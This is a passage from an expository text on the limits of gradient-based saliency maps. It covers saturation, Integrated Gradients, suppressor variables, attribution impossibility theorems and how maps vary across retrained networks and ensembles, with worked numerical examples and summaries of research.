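The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. Because of this saturation, the gradient at $x = 2$ is 0, even though removing the input would lower the output to 0. Differentiating the log-odds prevents a derivative from vanishing merely because a probability is near 1, but it doesn't help here because the flat part is inside the network.

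Saturation can also come from redundancy. Suppose either of two pixels is enough for the network to recognise an object, so that $f = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, and both pixels have the value 1. Both derivatives are then 0, and blacking out one pixel leaves the output at 1, so an analyst has to change both pixels to discover that the network uses them.

Averaging over draws helps only if the draws saturate at different points. Suppose one draw computes $\min(1, x)$ and another computes $\min(1, x/3)$. At $x = 2$ their outputs are 1 and 0.67, and their slopes are 0 and 0.33. The averaged prediction is 0.83 with a slope of 0.17, so the pixel appears on the map only because of the second draw. If every draw is flat at $x = 2$, the averaged slope is exactly 0. Adding noise to the image helps only slightly. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 pushes $x = 2$ below 1 in about 0.04% of samples, so the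 SmoothGrad slope for the original example is 0.0004.

Sundararajan and colleagues propose Integrated Gradients as a remedy. The method needs a baseline image $x'$ that stands for the absence of the object, usually a black one. It adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the actual image and multiplies by the difference between the two:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

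In the first example, with $x = 2$ and a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The integral is 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives a score of 1. In the example with two redundant pixels, each pixel scores 0.5. The scores always add up to the difference between the outputs for the image and the baseline, a property called completeness.

The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* warns that the choice of baseline has a big effect on the explanation. For example, if a network responds to dark pixels, $f(x) = 1 - x$, a black pixel ($x = 0$) scores 0 with a black baseline, because it does not differ from the baseline, and 1 with a white baseline. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline, like gradient times input, therefore cannot highlight the black ball. Sundararajan and colleagues accept an image of random noise as an alternative baseline but find that black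 can give cleaner pictures of edges.

Completeness does not determine how to divide the credit. For $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$. The Shapley–Shubik method, from economics, switches the inputs on one at a time in every possible order and gives each input half. Both methods satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one is "somewhat subjective". They argued that the straight path is the only one that treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that other paths keep completeness but may lose this symmetry. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims.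 It then proves uniqueness under four different sets of conditions.

The part of the path where the output is flat can still influence the scores. If two pixels have derivatives of +5 and −5 and brighten at the same rate along the path, the output stays constant while the pixels accumulate large scores of opposite sign. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) questions the intuition that the steep part dominates the scores.

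The method is also slower. Sundararajan and colleagues needed 20 to 300 steps to approximate the integral to within 5%. With 300 steps for each of 100 draws, and 0.05 seconds per pass, one averaged map takes 25 minutes instead of 5 seconds. An analyst can save most of that time by sampling a new draw and a new point on the path in every pass, because this estimates the same average.

A gradient of 0 at $x = 2$ still correctly shows that a small change would not matter. Integrated Gradients instead divides up the change in output from the baseline. An applicant who wants to know what small improvement would change a decision needs the gradient, while someone who wants to know what the decision was based on is closer to needing Integrated Gradients.

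### Pixels that cancel noise

Some inputs have a large gradient although they contain no information about the target. Suppose one pixel shows a field through haze and a second pixel shows dark water through the same haze. Write $s$ for the brightness of the field, which the model has to predict, and $n$ for the haze:

$$x_1 = s + n, \qquad x_2 = n.$$

If $s$ and $n$ are independent and average zero, the expected squared error of a linear model $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ is

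$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s - w_1 x_1 - w_2 x_2)^2\big] = (1 - w_1)^2\,\sigma_s^2 + (w_1 + w_2)^2\,\sigma_n^2.$$

The error is zero only at $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = -1$, so the best model is $x_1 - x_2$. The water pixel gets a gradient of −1 although it is unrelated to the field. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. The two pixels are equally bright on a magnitude map.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues drew brain researchers' attention to this problem in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014). One of their examples is a surgeon who must know where a function originates to decide where to remove brain tissue. The surgeon cannot learn this from a large weight, because the weight may belong to a location that records only noise.

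The suppressor's weight can even be larger in size than the informative pixel's. If the water pixel picks up only a tenth of the haze, so that $x_2 = 0.1n$, its best weight is −10. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) shows that, in linear models generally, changing the direction of the noise changes the weights even when the signal stays the same. An imperfect suppressor gets a smaller but nonzero weight. If the water pixel contains the full haze plus independent noise, and the signal, haze and noise have equal variance, the best weights are 2/3 and −1/3.

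Averaging over draws preserves the error. With enough data, every well-trained draw has a weight near −1 on the water pixel, so the averaged map shows it clearly, with a small standard deviation. A map that keeps only the pixels on which nearly all draws agree would also include it. Agreement between draws shows that the data determine the gradient, but it does not show that the pixel is related to the target.

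Integrated Gradients has the same problem. With $s = 0.3$, $n = 0.5$ and a baseline of zero, it gives the two inputs scores of 0.8 and −0.5. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives formulas for the scores of popular explanation methods in a similar two-input problem and finds that several of the methods give the suppressor a non-zero score whenever the inputs are correlated. *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients* (2020) describes the same criticism of Integrated Gradients and other gradient methods.

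Defenders of the map can reply that it describes the model correctly and is misleading only about the world. In the terms of Chen and colleagues, a gradient is true to the model. The model subtracts $x_2$, so brightening that pixel in the file lowers the output. An engineer who wants to know whether a faulty sensor at that pixel would spoil the predictions needs this derivative of −1.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, think this reply concedes too much. They use an equivalent example to question what it means for a model to base its decision on an input. If the haze really thickens, both pixels brighten equally, the two effects cancel and the output stays the same. Giving weight to a pixel that shows haze therefore makes the model as a whole insensitive to haze. They apply the point to a hiring model with a non-zero weight on a protected attribute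 such as sex. The derivative is the same whether the model uses that weight to exploit the attribute or to remove the attribute's influence from other inputs.

The reply therefore holds for claims about how editing the image would change the model's output, and it is a good reply to anyone who calls the map false. But most people would take a bright pixel as a sign that the pixel carries evidence, and the reply does not justify that reading.

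An analyst needs data as well as the model to separate the two roles. For linear models, Haufe and colleagues recommend relating each input separately to the model's output, for example by dividing their covariance across many images by the variance of the output. In the haze example the output equals $s$, so the field pixel scores 1 and the water pixel scores 0. This measure has the opposite weakness, because a third pixel that duplicated the field pixel would also score 1 even if the model gave it no weight.

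### Pixels that never change alone

A partial derivative describes the effect of brightening one pixel alone. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs usually have similar values, so this change produces an image unlike any in the training data.

In the extreme case, two neighbouring pixels are always equal and the target is their common value. Any model $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ with $w_1 + w_2 = 1$ then predicts perfectly. The weights (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (50, −49) give the same prediction for every image that can occur, but very different saliency maps. The training data determine that brightening both pixels by one unit raises the prediction by one unit, but not what happens when one pixel is brightened and the other darkened. These models differ only on images that never occur, whereas Srinivas and Fleuret's objection to logit gradients concerned changes to a network that leave its predictions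 the same for every image.

Averaging helps in this case, but it adds no information. If the prior gives each weight an independent normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the posterior for each weight has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71. The averaged map approaches (0.5, 0.5) as the number of draws grows. The split is even because the prior is the same for both pixels, and a different prior could give a different split from the same data. In a deep ensemble, the random starts and the training procedure determine the split.

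The sum of the signed derivatives over a small block of pixels is better determined, since it equals 1 in every draw. It measures the effect of brightening the whole block, which is much more like the changes in real images. The analyst loses some resolution and has to add the derivatives before taking any magnitude.

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) study rankings of correlated inputs, where each input has a single importance score across a whole data set rather than a map for one image. They prove that if equally good models disagree about the order, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning that it ranks every input. If one model ranks the first input higher and another ranks the second higher, a ranking faithful to both must change between them. Averaging over retrained models restores stability but produces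 ties. In their survey of 77 public data sets, 68% had unstable rankings, and averaging at least 25 models brought the rate of reversals below 1%. Their evidence comes mostly from Shapley values on tabular data, but the arithmetic of the two equal pixels suggests that the trade-off applies to image gradients too.

Unrealistic images also make maps harder to check. A common test alters the pixels that a map ranks highest and measures the drop in the model's score. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the score may drop simply because the altered image is unlike anything in the network's training data.

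### Changing the picture and changing the place

Even if the map describes realistic changes to the picture, it does not estimate the effect of changing the place in the picture. Suppose richer villages buy metal roofs, which look bright from above. Let a village's wealth be $w$ and its roof brightness be $r = w + u$, where $u$ is variation in roofing that is independent of wealth. If $w$ and $u$ have equal variance and mean zero, the best linear prediction of wealth is $0.5r$. If an aid agency then hands out metal roofs and raises $r$ by 1, predicted wealth rises by 0.5, but actual wealth does not change if roofs have no effect on it.

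The derivative of 0.5 is correct for the model, and the model is the best available predictor, but treating the derivative as a causal effect is a mistake. More data or more draws would only make the analyst more certain of the 0.5. Haufe and colleagues give a medical example. A genetic condition may cause a symptom that a model can use to detect the condition, but treating the symptom does not cure the condition.

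A single derivative also doesn't give the model's response to a real change. A new road changes many pixels, some by a lot. The linear approximation behind saliency maps multiplies each derivative by the change at that pixel and channel, then adds up the results. The map contains the derivatives but not the changes, and the approximation fails if the changes are large enough to reach a flat region or cross a kink. An analyst who has pictures of similar places with and without a road can find the model's response to the road by running the model on both and comparing the outputs. To learn the road's effect on the people who live there, researchers need an experiment, or assumptions strong enough to replace one.

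Randomising an aid programme lets researchers estimate the effect of the aid in different kinds of places, but the places still differ in many ways that nobody randomised. A pixel that predicts a large effect may therefore only be a marker for some other difference between the places.

### What the impossibility theorems cover

Feature attribution methods give each input a score. Bilodeau and colleagues proved the best-known limit on these methods in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024). In their setup, a user sees the scores for one example and has to choose between two hypotheses about how the model behaves near it. For example, $H_1$ may be that raising an input raises the output, and $H_0$ that raising it lowers the output.

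The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. Linear means that the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their scores. The class of possible models has to be rich enough that behaviour near the example does not determine behaviour further away. Piecewise linear functions with enough pieces satisfy this, and so do ordinary neural networks. The baseline also has to reach beyond the neighbourhood that the user asks about. Under these conditions, every rule for turning scores into an answer satisfies

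$$\inf_{f \in H_1} \Pr(\text{rule picks } H_1) \;+\; \inf_{f \in H_0} \Pr(\text{rule picks } H_0) \;\le\; 1.$$

Each term is the rule's success rate for the least favourable model of that kind. Flipping a coin already achieves a total of 1.

Two functions of a single pixel show how this happens. The pixel's value is 1 and the baseline is 0:

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = \begin{cases} 3x & \text{if } x \le 0.5 \\ 2 - x & \text{if } x > 0.5. \end{cases}$$

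Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the pixel's value, so completeness requires the pixel's score to be 1 for both. Brightening the pixel raises $f$ and lowers $g$. If a rule maps a score of 1 to the answer "raises" with probability $q$, it is right with probability $q$ for $f$ and $1 - q$ for $g$, and these two probabilities add up to 1. The argument also works when the image has other pixels that the model ignores. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove that a complete method that gives unused inputs a score of zero must give the one used input the whole difference in output.

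Plain gradients do not fall under the theorem, because they are linear but not complete. At $x = 1$ the gradient of $f$ is +1 and that of $g$ is −1, which answers the user's question correctly. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient does succeed for small enough changes. How small depends on the model. If the slope changes by at most $M$ per unit of $x$, the gradient predicts the right direction for every step $h$ with

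$$|h| < \frac{2\,|f'(x)|}{M}.$$

With a slope of 0.5 and $M = 10$, this guarantees the direction of the output's change for steps smaller than 0.1. A saliency map does not show $M$, so a reader can't tell from the map how far the guarantee extends. For $g$, lowering the pixel from 1 to 0.2 reduces the output to 0.6, but the gradient predicts a rise to 1.8.

The exemption is of little use for questions about changes as large as this one. However, the theorem is about the worst case and does not show that typical networks resemble $g$. Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define the question first and then evaluate the model repeatedly on inputs chosen to answer it. For example, to find out what happens when a patch darkens by 0.3, a user would darken the patch and run the model.

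An Integrated Gradients map averaged over draws is the map of the averaged prediction, and the theorem applies to that function too.

The theorem limits what a user can infer from the scores of attribution methods that are both complete and linear. Later papers sometimes overstate this result. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* presents it as a limit on every attribution method, and Caraker and colleagues write that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although Integrated Gradients and Shapley values have both properties.

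Other researchers have since found limits under different assumptions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single inputs fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, while scores for groups can succeed. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2025) finds that LIME, which fits a simple model around one example, and local Shapley values do not reliably detect locally important inputs, even when the inputs are independent and the computation is exact.

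Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that any complete and linear method that ignores unused inputs equals the gradient multiplied by the input's difference from the baseline, plus a remainder. If the method also changes smoothly with the model, the remainder is at most proportional to the model's curvature and the number of inputs. All such methods therefore give nearly the same map for a nearly linear model. But for the satellite square, with its 3.1 million numbers, the bound is too loose to guarantee much. Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that completeness is too restrictive and keep only linearity, which plain gradients satisfy.

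Fokkema et al. (2023) prove a limit that does affect plain gradients. No single method can guarantee scores that change only slightly when the input changes slightly and also always point towards a change that would achieve what the user wants. Suppose the output is $x^2$ and the user wants it to reach 0.81 by moving $x$ at most 1 unit. From $x = 0.5$ only an increase works, and from $x = -0.5$ only a decrease works. A score that changes continuously from negative to positive must be zero somewhere in between, and there it points to no change even though a suitable one exists. The gradient, $2x$, is zero at $x = 0$, where moving 1 unit in either direction would succeed.

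Averaging does not remove the zero slope of $x^2$ at $x = 0$. Averaging over zero-mean input noise with variance $\sigma^2$ turns $x^2$ into $x^2 + \sigma^2$, which has the same slope. Averaging two draws of the function with minima at −0.2 and 0.2 gives $x^2 + 0.04$, whose slope is also $2x$. Fokkema et al. discuss one possible solution, which is to let a method return several answers for the same input. Here, one answer would point toward larger $x$ and the other toward smaller $x$.

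## Experiments that retrain or resample the model

In theory, training data leave much of a gradient map undetermined. Training the same network many times and comparing the maps shows how much this matters in practice. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 copies of ResNet18, a common convolutional network, on Imagenette, a collection of photographs in ten classes. The copies differed only in their random starting weights and random choices during training, such as image order. Their accuracy on held-out photographs ranged from 87.4% to 89.1%.

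For each held-out photograph, the three researchers computed signed logit gradients in every copy. They then took the mean $\mu_i$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ across copies for each input value $i$, and calculated one signal-to-noise ratio for the whole map:

$$r = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\lVert \sigma \rVert} = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i \mu_i^2}}{\sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}}.$$

The average ratio of signal to noise was about 0.59, so the noise was about 70% larger than the signal. With two other architectures and a second set of photographs, CIFAR-10, the averages ranged from 0.44 to 0.59.

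The ratio also indicates how similar the maps of two copies are. If their noise is independent, the product of the two maps averages $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$, while the squared length of each map averages $\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \lVert\sigma\rVert^2$. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones, is therefore about

$$\frac{r^2}{1 + r^2} = \frac{0.35}{1.35} \approx 0.26.$$

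Even 0.59 is slightly too high, because the mean of 30 maps still contains a thirtieth of the noise variance. Leftover noise also makes a magnitude map from a few draws too bright. Correcting for it by subtracting 1/30 from $r^2$ lowers the ratio to 0.56. Maps of pure noise would have a measured ratio of about 0.18.

Woerl and colleagues found no correlation between the quality of a prediction and the signal-to-noise ratio of its saliency map, so a good prediction does not guarantee a stable map. For one photograph of a golf ball, the maps from different copies of the model highlighted areas that hardly overlapped. They chose such examples by hand to show that large differences are possible, so the averages are better evidence of what is typical.

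Each copy's map is still correct for that copy, but the variation matters to someone who uses a map to learn about the world, because another training run could have led them to a different conclusion. The figures are for logits, whose gradients can differ even between networks with identical predictions, so some of the measured variation may have no effect on predictions. The ratio for probability maps, the kind in the Uganda paper, could be higher or lower.

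### Where the variation comes from

To separate the effect of the starting weights from that of later random choices, Woerl and colleagues trained a group of ResNet18 networks from identical starting weights. The ratio was 0.830, compared with 0.694 for a group with different starting weights. (This second group had a higher ratio than the networks in the main experiment, so the comparison is only meaningful between these two groups.)

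These two numbers allow a rough estimate of how much the starting weights contribute. Set the squared size of the signal to 1, and let $B$ be the noise variance due to the starting weights and $W$ the variance due to everything else. When all copies share the same starting weights, any pattern caused by those weights appears in every copy and counts as signal. This gives two equations:

$$\frac{1}{B + W} = 0.694^2, \qquad \frac{1 + B}{W} = 0.830^2.$$

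The solution is $B \approx 0.25$ and $W \approx 1.82$, so the starting weights account for only about 12% of the variance. This suggests that most of what the paper calls initialization noise arises during training, although the estimate treats one set of starting weights as typical and uses ratios averaged over images.

The main experiment used a fast training schedule, which might have caused the noise. Another 30 networks, trained with a slower, more traditional method, were slightly less accurate and had a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.79, so the noise was smaller but still exceeded the signal. Changing the type of normalization layer made almost no difference. A network with smooth units instead of kinked ones had a ratio of 0.585, so kinks are not the main cause either.

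Depth and width had clearer effects. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the researchers trained 20 copies each of many simple networks with one to four convolutional layers and 4 to 128 filters. More layers lowered the ratio. More filters raised it roughly in proportion to the square root of their number, as expected if the paths through the network carry partly independent noise. Nonlinear units caused the largest drop. Single-layer linear networks, whose training problem has no separate local optima, had by far the most stable maps. These results are consistent with nonlinear networks either amplifying small numerical differences or settling into different solutions.

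*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) proves that two classifiers can give every image the same label and still have completely different gradients. Given any two-class classifier that chooses the first class when its score is positive, and any bounded, continuous and piecewise differentiable function, one can build a second classifier that assigns the same labels but has that function's gradient everywhere except close to the boundary between the classes. For example, if the first classifier uses the score $x - 0.5$, the second can use $\sin(50x) + 1.1$ to the right of 0.5 and $\sin(50x) - 1.1$ to the left, with a short connecting piece in between. The labels are the same, but the slope of the second score varies between −50 and 50.

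The proof preserves a classifier's labels but not its probabilities. Ordinary training also penalizes poor probabilities, which rules out many of the classifiers the proof allows. The theorem shows only what is possible at equal accuracy, so experiments are needed to find how far trained networks differ. Black and colleagues trained 200 networks on Fashion-MNIST with different random seeds and compared their gradient maps using structural similarity, an index of visual likeness that is 1 for identical pictures. Maps of the same garment from two networks had an average similarity of 0.25, while maps of two different garments from the same network had a similarity of 0.50. By this measure, the choice of network affected the map more than the choice of garment, but the Pearson correlation was 0.61 in both comparisons.

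Very small changes to the training data also matter. When Black and colleagues left out a single training picture and kept everything else the same, the similarity between maps of the same garment was only 0.62. On a dataset of credit applicants, a feature sometimes counted for a decision in one network and against the same decision in another.

### How many networks to average

If the noise in different networks is independent, averaging $n$ of them leaves the signal unchanged and divides the noise by $\sqrt{n}$. The ratio becomes $r\sqrt{n}$, and reaching a target ratio $t$ takes

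$$n = \left(\frac{t}{r}\right)^2$$

networks. Going from 0.59 to 3 takes $(3/0.59)^2 \approx 26$ networks, or 29 if the starting ratio is the corrected 0.56. At a ratio of 3, two averages from separate groups of networks have a cosine similarity of about 0.9.

Woerl and colleagues also measured the ratio for other explanation methods. The table gives their results for ResNet18 on Imagenette and the number of networks the formula requires for a ratio of 3. They applied SmoothGrad on top of Integrated Gradients. SHAP approximates Shapley values, and DeepLIFT compares a network's internal activity for the input image with its activity for a reference image.

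| Method | Ratio for one network | Networks needed for a ratio of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.589 | 26 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.695 | 19 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.681 | 20 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.650 | 22 |
| SHAP | 0.386 | 61 |
| LIME | 0.997 | 10 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 1.171 | 7 |
| Grad-CAM, top layer | 2.363 | 2 |

Smoothing over noisy copies of the image makes a map look cleaner, but most of the variation between networks remains. Only Grad-CAM had ratios above 1. Part of its advantage may be an artefact of the measure, because Grad-CAM usually sets negative values to zero, and the remaining positive values cannot cancel in the mean. If a map contained only normally distributed noise with a mean of zero, setting its negative values to zero would raise its ratio from 0 to about 0.68. Top-layer Grad-CAM maps are also very coarse, which hides small differences in location.

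SHAP had the lowest ratio in every setting. The three researchers do not take this as evidence that SHAP is a bad method, because a method that describes each network more precisely may show the differences between networks more clearly.

They conclude that tens of networks are enough to reach acceptable ratios. They calculate that averaging 30 networks multiplies the ratio by 5.5 and averaging 50 multiplies it by 7, which puts every method well above 1. This is a little optimistic for SHAP on VGG19, where the ratio on CIFAR-10 was 0.252. Averaging 30 networks would raise it to 1.4, but only to about 0.95 after correcting for noise in the measured signal.

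A map can also have a good overall ratio and still contain noisy pixels. Suppose the ratio at a background pixel is 0.1 for a single network. Averaging 26 networks raises it to 0.5, and raising it to 3 would take 900 networks. A reader can therefore trust the bright areas of such an average much more than the faint ones.

Black and colleagues tested averaging with ensembles of up to 20 networks. They report that simple ensembling doubled the agreement between maps on key measures, on average over their data sets. Most of these data sets were tables of numbers rather than images. They say the similarity grows linearly with ensemble size. By the reasoning above, the similarity between two averages is about $nr^2/(1 + nr^2)$, which is nearly linear in $n$ while $nr^2$ is small but flattens as the similarity approaches 1.

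Their selective ensembles also refuse to classify an image if the vote is too close. An ensemble answers only if a two-sided test at the 5% level rejects the hypothesis that the two leading classes are equally popular among all networks the training procedure might produce. An ensemble of five always refuses, because even a unanimous vote has a probability of $2 \times (1/2)^5 = 0.0625$ under that hypothesis. With ten networks and two classes, a 9–1 vote is enough (p = 0.02), but an 8–2 vote is not (p = 0.11). Ensembles of ten refused about 6% of the Fashion-MNIST images and never disagreed with one another on the rest. Refusal made the maps noticeably more stable only where it was common, as in the data on credit applicants.

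### Draws from a single network

Training 26 networks is expensive, so analysts often sample many versions of one trained network through dropout or a variational posterior. These draws usually stay near one solution. Let $V_b$ be the variance of the gradient between separately trained networks and $V_w$ the variance between draws within one network. With $K$ networks and $n$ draws from each, the variance of the averaged gradient is

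$$\frac{V_b}{K} + \frac{V_w}{Kn}.$$

With only one network, more dropout draws reduce the second term but not the first. Suppose separately trained networks differ as much as in the ResNet18 experiment even after each map is averaged over dropout draws. Averaging a million draws from one network would then still give a map with a ratio of 0.59 when used to estimate what the training data determine, although it would be an almost exact map of that network's own dropout-averaged prediction.

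Draws from one network can still differ considerably. Bykov and colleagues found seven groups of maps for a picture of trousers using a single small network with dropout. The mean map does not show which areas the network uses together. If 60% of the draws respond only to a trouser leg and 40% only to the waistband, the mean of the absolute gradients can be the same as if every draw responded to both areas in those proportions. The groups show that the draws vary in shape as well as strength. They are weaker evidence that the network has exactly seven strategies, because a clustering algorithm can also divide continuous variation into groups.

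In a larger experiment, Bykov and colleagues compared an ensemble of 100 networks with two approximations based on a single network, dropout and the Laplace method. The task was to recognise handwritten digits placed on unrelated photographs, so the evidence should lie on the digit. They drew 100 maps for each of 10,000 test images using layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backward through a network, dividing its output among the units in each layer.

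The mean map placed 94% of its positive relevance on the digit for the ensemble, 91% for dropout and 85% for the Laplace approximation. A random map would have placed 25% there. For dropout and the Laplace approximation, a single map from the network with mean weights did about as well, at 92% and 85%. Averaging over draws near one solution therefore made almost no difference to this measure. The ensemble scored highest, but the comparison includes no single-network result for it, so it is unclear how much of its lead came from averaging.

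Bykov and colleagues also measured how often a randomly chosen digit pixel had a higher value than a randomly chosen background pixel. For the ensemble, the mean map scored 0.50, no better than chance. The union map (the 95th percentile) scored 0.88, and the intersection map (the 5th) scored 0.16. They conclude that the union shows more of what the networks have learned about the object.

Noise could also produce this pattern. Suppose the values on the digit vary strongly between draws around a mean of zero, while the background values stay close to zero. About half the digit pixels in the mean map would then be slightly positive and half slightly negative, giving a score near 0.50. Almost all the digit pixels would be positive in the union and negative in the intersection. The union would therefore outline the digit well even if the same pixel counted for the answer in some networks and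 against it in others.

The gain from averaging was also small for images of lung tissue. The score for locating cancer cells was 0.653 for the map with mean weights, 0.664 for the mean map and 0.718 for the union, with a standard deviation between images of about 0.17.

Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro compared draws from deep ensembles, dropout, DropConnect and flipout. They combined each with two explanation methods, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals at each layer of the backward pass. They used small photographs of objects and facial expressions. Guided backpropagation varied less than Integrated Gradients with all four kinds of draws, and they recommend it with any of the four. They judged the variation mostly by eye from two example images and did not test plain gradients.

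They also removed pixels in the order given by each map and recorded how quickly the class score fell, then repeated the test in reverse by adding pixels to a noisy image. Averaged over the ten object classes, the mean maps from guided backpropagation did better at removal, while those from Integrated Gradients did slightly better at insertion. This was true for all four kinds of draws, so the steadier method was not clearly better. Maps of the standard deviation ranked the pixels about as well as maps of the mean, probably because large values also tend to vary more in absolute terms. A bright area on a standard deviation map may therefore just be an area that matters to the prediction, and an analyst also needs the mean to tell whether the draws disagree about it.

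*Is It Certainly a Deepfake?* applies variational draws to detectors of faked faces. It starts each Bayesian detector from a pretrained network, which probably keeps the draws near that network's solution. The averaged maps were more diffuse than the ordinary ones, with blobs in the middle of the face. The paper calls this plausible because most traces of manipulation lie there. But averaging coarse maps that differ slightly in position would also produce a central blob. The comparison was also only visual.

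The averaged map can also explain a less accurate model than the original. Converting an EfficientNet detector to a Bayesian version lowered its accuracy from 99.4% to 90.9%, although a ResNet18 detector improved slightly. Dropout can also reduce accuracy. On one type of fake, a ResNet18 detector was 97.8% accurate with a dropout rate of 20% and 50.3% accurate with a rate of 50%. At the higher rate, an averaged map would explain a detector that does no better than chance. Checking the accuracy of the averaged prediction before drawing any maps takes little extra work.

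### Pretrained networks and vision transformers

Many image models now start from weights pretrained on a large collection of photographs, which can make their maps much more stable. Black and colleagues also trained 200 networks to recognise eight types of tissue in images of colorectal cancer, all starting from the same pretrained ResNet50. Maps of the same image from two of these networks had a structural similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.25 for the clothing networks. The shared pretraining is a likely reason, but the architecture and the images also differed.

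*Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts (2025)* compared the visual concepts inside vision transformers adapted to recognise bird species. These networks divide an image into patches and exchange information between them. Two models with the same pretraining but different random seeds had an average similarity of about 0.89, while models with different pretraining had a similarity of about 0.80. The study measured concepts instead of gradient maps, but it suggests that changing only the seed during adaptation understates the uncertainty, because the members of an ensemble adapted from one pretrained model can agree on a pattern that another pretrained model would not produce.

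Vision transformers trained with different seeds can give qualitatively different results. *The Explainability Illusion (2026)* examines patch decoding, which tries to read a class from a network's internal representation of each patch, and classifies networks as aligned, inverted or unexplainable. In one configuration, three networks trained on identical data with different seeds included one of each type. An explanation that works on one trained transformer may therefore fail on another, but these results do not concern gradients and cannot show how many transformers an analyst would need to average.

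Coarser summaries may be more reliable than individual maps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations (2025)* looks for misleading cues by comparing how different models rank the regions of an image. It acknowledges that individual maps vary with the seed, but reports that the correlations between rankings were highly stable for two convolutional networks. The maps were made with Grad-CAM, which varied least in the ResNet18 experiment, so the result may not carry over to plain gradients.

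Results from convolutional networks may also not apply to transformers. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 explanation methods on eight architectures and found that rankings on convolutional networks did not reliably hold for transformers. The benchmark varies the architecture but not the training seed, so the number of networks needed for a stable gradient map of a transformer is still unknown.

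### Stable maps can be wrong

Guided backpropagation, the steadiest method in the comparison by Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro, is also the clearest example of why stability should not be treated as accuracy. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps (2018)* shows that its maps look much like the input image multiplied by the output of an edge detector. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI (2024)* summarises the same research as finding that some methods, including guided backpropagation, are independent of the model's parameters and training data. An edge detector gives the same map for every network, so the map's standard deviation across draws is zero even though it explains none of the networks.

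Nishankar and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a transformer. Attention rollout, which traces how information moves between patches, gave consistently stable explanations when the image changed slightly, but located objects poorly.

Even pure noise can look stable when unsigned values are averaged. Suppose the three channel derivatives at a pixel are independent normal noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $s$. The gradient's length then has a mean of about $1.60s$ and a standard deviation of about $0.67s$, so its signal-to-noise ratio is 2.4 for a single network and 12 for an average over 26 networks. The averaged length would show the pixel clearly and consistently, although the pixel has no effect on the averaged prediction.

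Other errors come from causes that all the networks share. In the horse photographs that Bykov and colleagues studied, nearly all the sampled networks relied on a watermark. The map correctly showed what the networks used, but anyone who took the watermark for a feature of horses would be wrong. Architecture can also cause shared errors. Some transformers process an image in fixed windows, and Nishankar and colleagues warn that this can leave artefacts along the window edges in gradient maps. Retraining does not move the windows, so averaging over seeds may preserve the artefacts.

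Woerl and colleagues acknowledge that their averages remove only the noise of training, and that the architecture and training settings still influence the maps. They did not average over architectures because it is unclear which ones to include and doing so would take a lot of computation. Comparing averaged maps from a few very different architectures is more practical. This could expose artefacts such as window edges, but not a watermark that every network learned from the same photographs.

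## Tests with planted features, scrambled weights and removed pixels

Saliency maps can agree with each other and still be wrong, so researchers need another standard for judging them. Ordinary photographs don't provide one, because nobody knows which pixels the network's answer depended on. Some researchers therefore build images in which they choose which pixels determine the correct answer. Others scramble a network's learned weights and check whether its maps change, or remove the pixels that a map ranks highest and measure how much the network's accuracy drops.

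### Planted features

In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) built sets of 40,000 greyscale pictures, 64 by 64 pixels each, of tetrominoes (figures made of four squares) on a noisy background. In the simplest problem, a T-shape near the top left marks one class and an L-shape near the bottom right marks the other. In a harder problem, every picture contains both shapes. It belongs to the first class if both are bright or both are dark, and to the second if one is bright and the other dark.

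Background pixels can act as suppressor variables when the background noise is smooth. Neighbouring pixels then share noise, so the network can use a background pixel to cancel the noise on the tetromino, as the water pixel cancelled the haze in the earlier example. This doesn't work if the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, because a background pixel then contains no information about the noise on the tetromino. The benchmark counts only the tetromino pixels as important.

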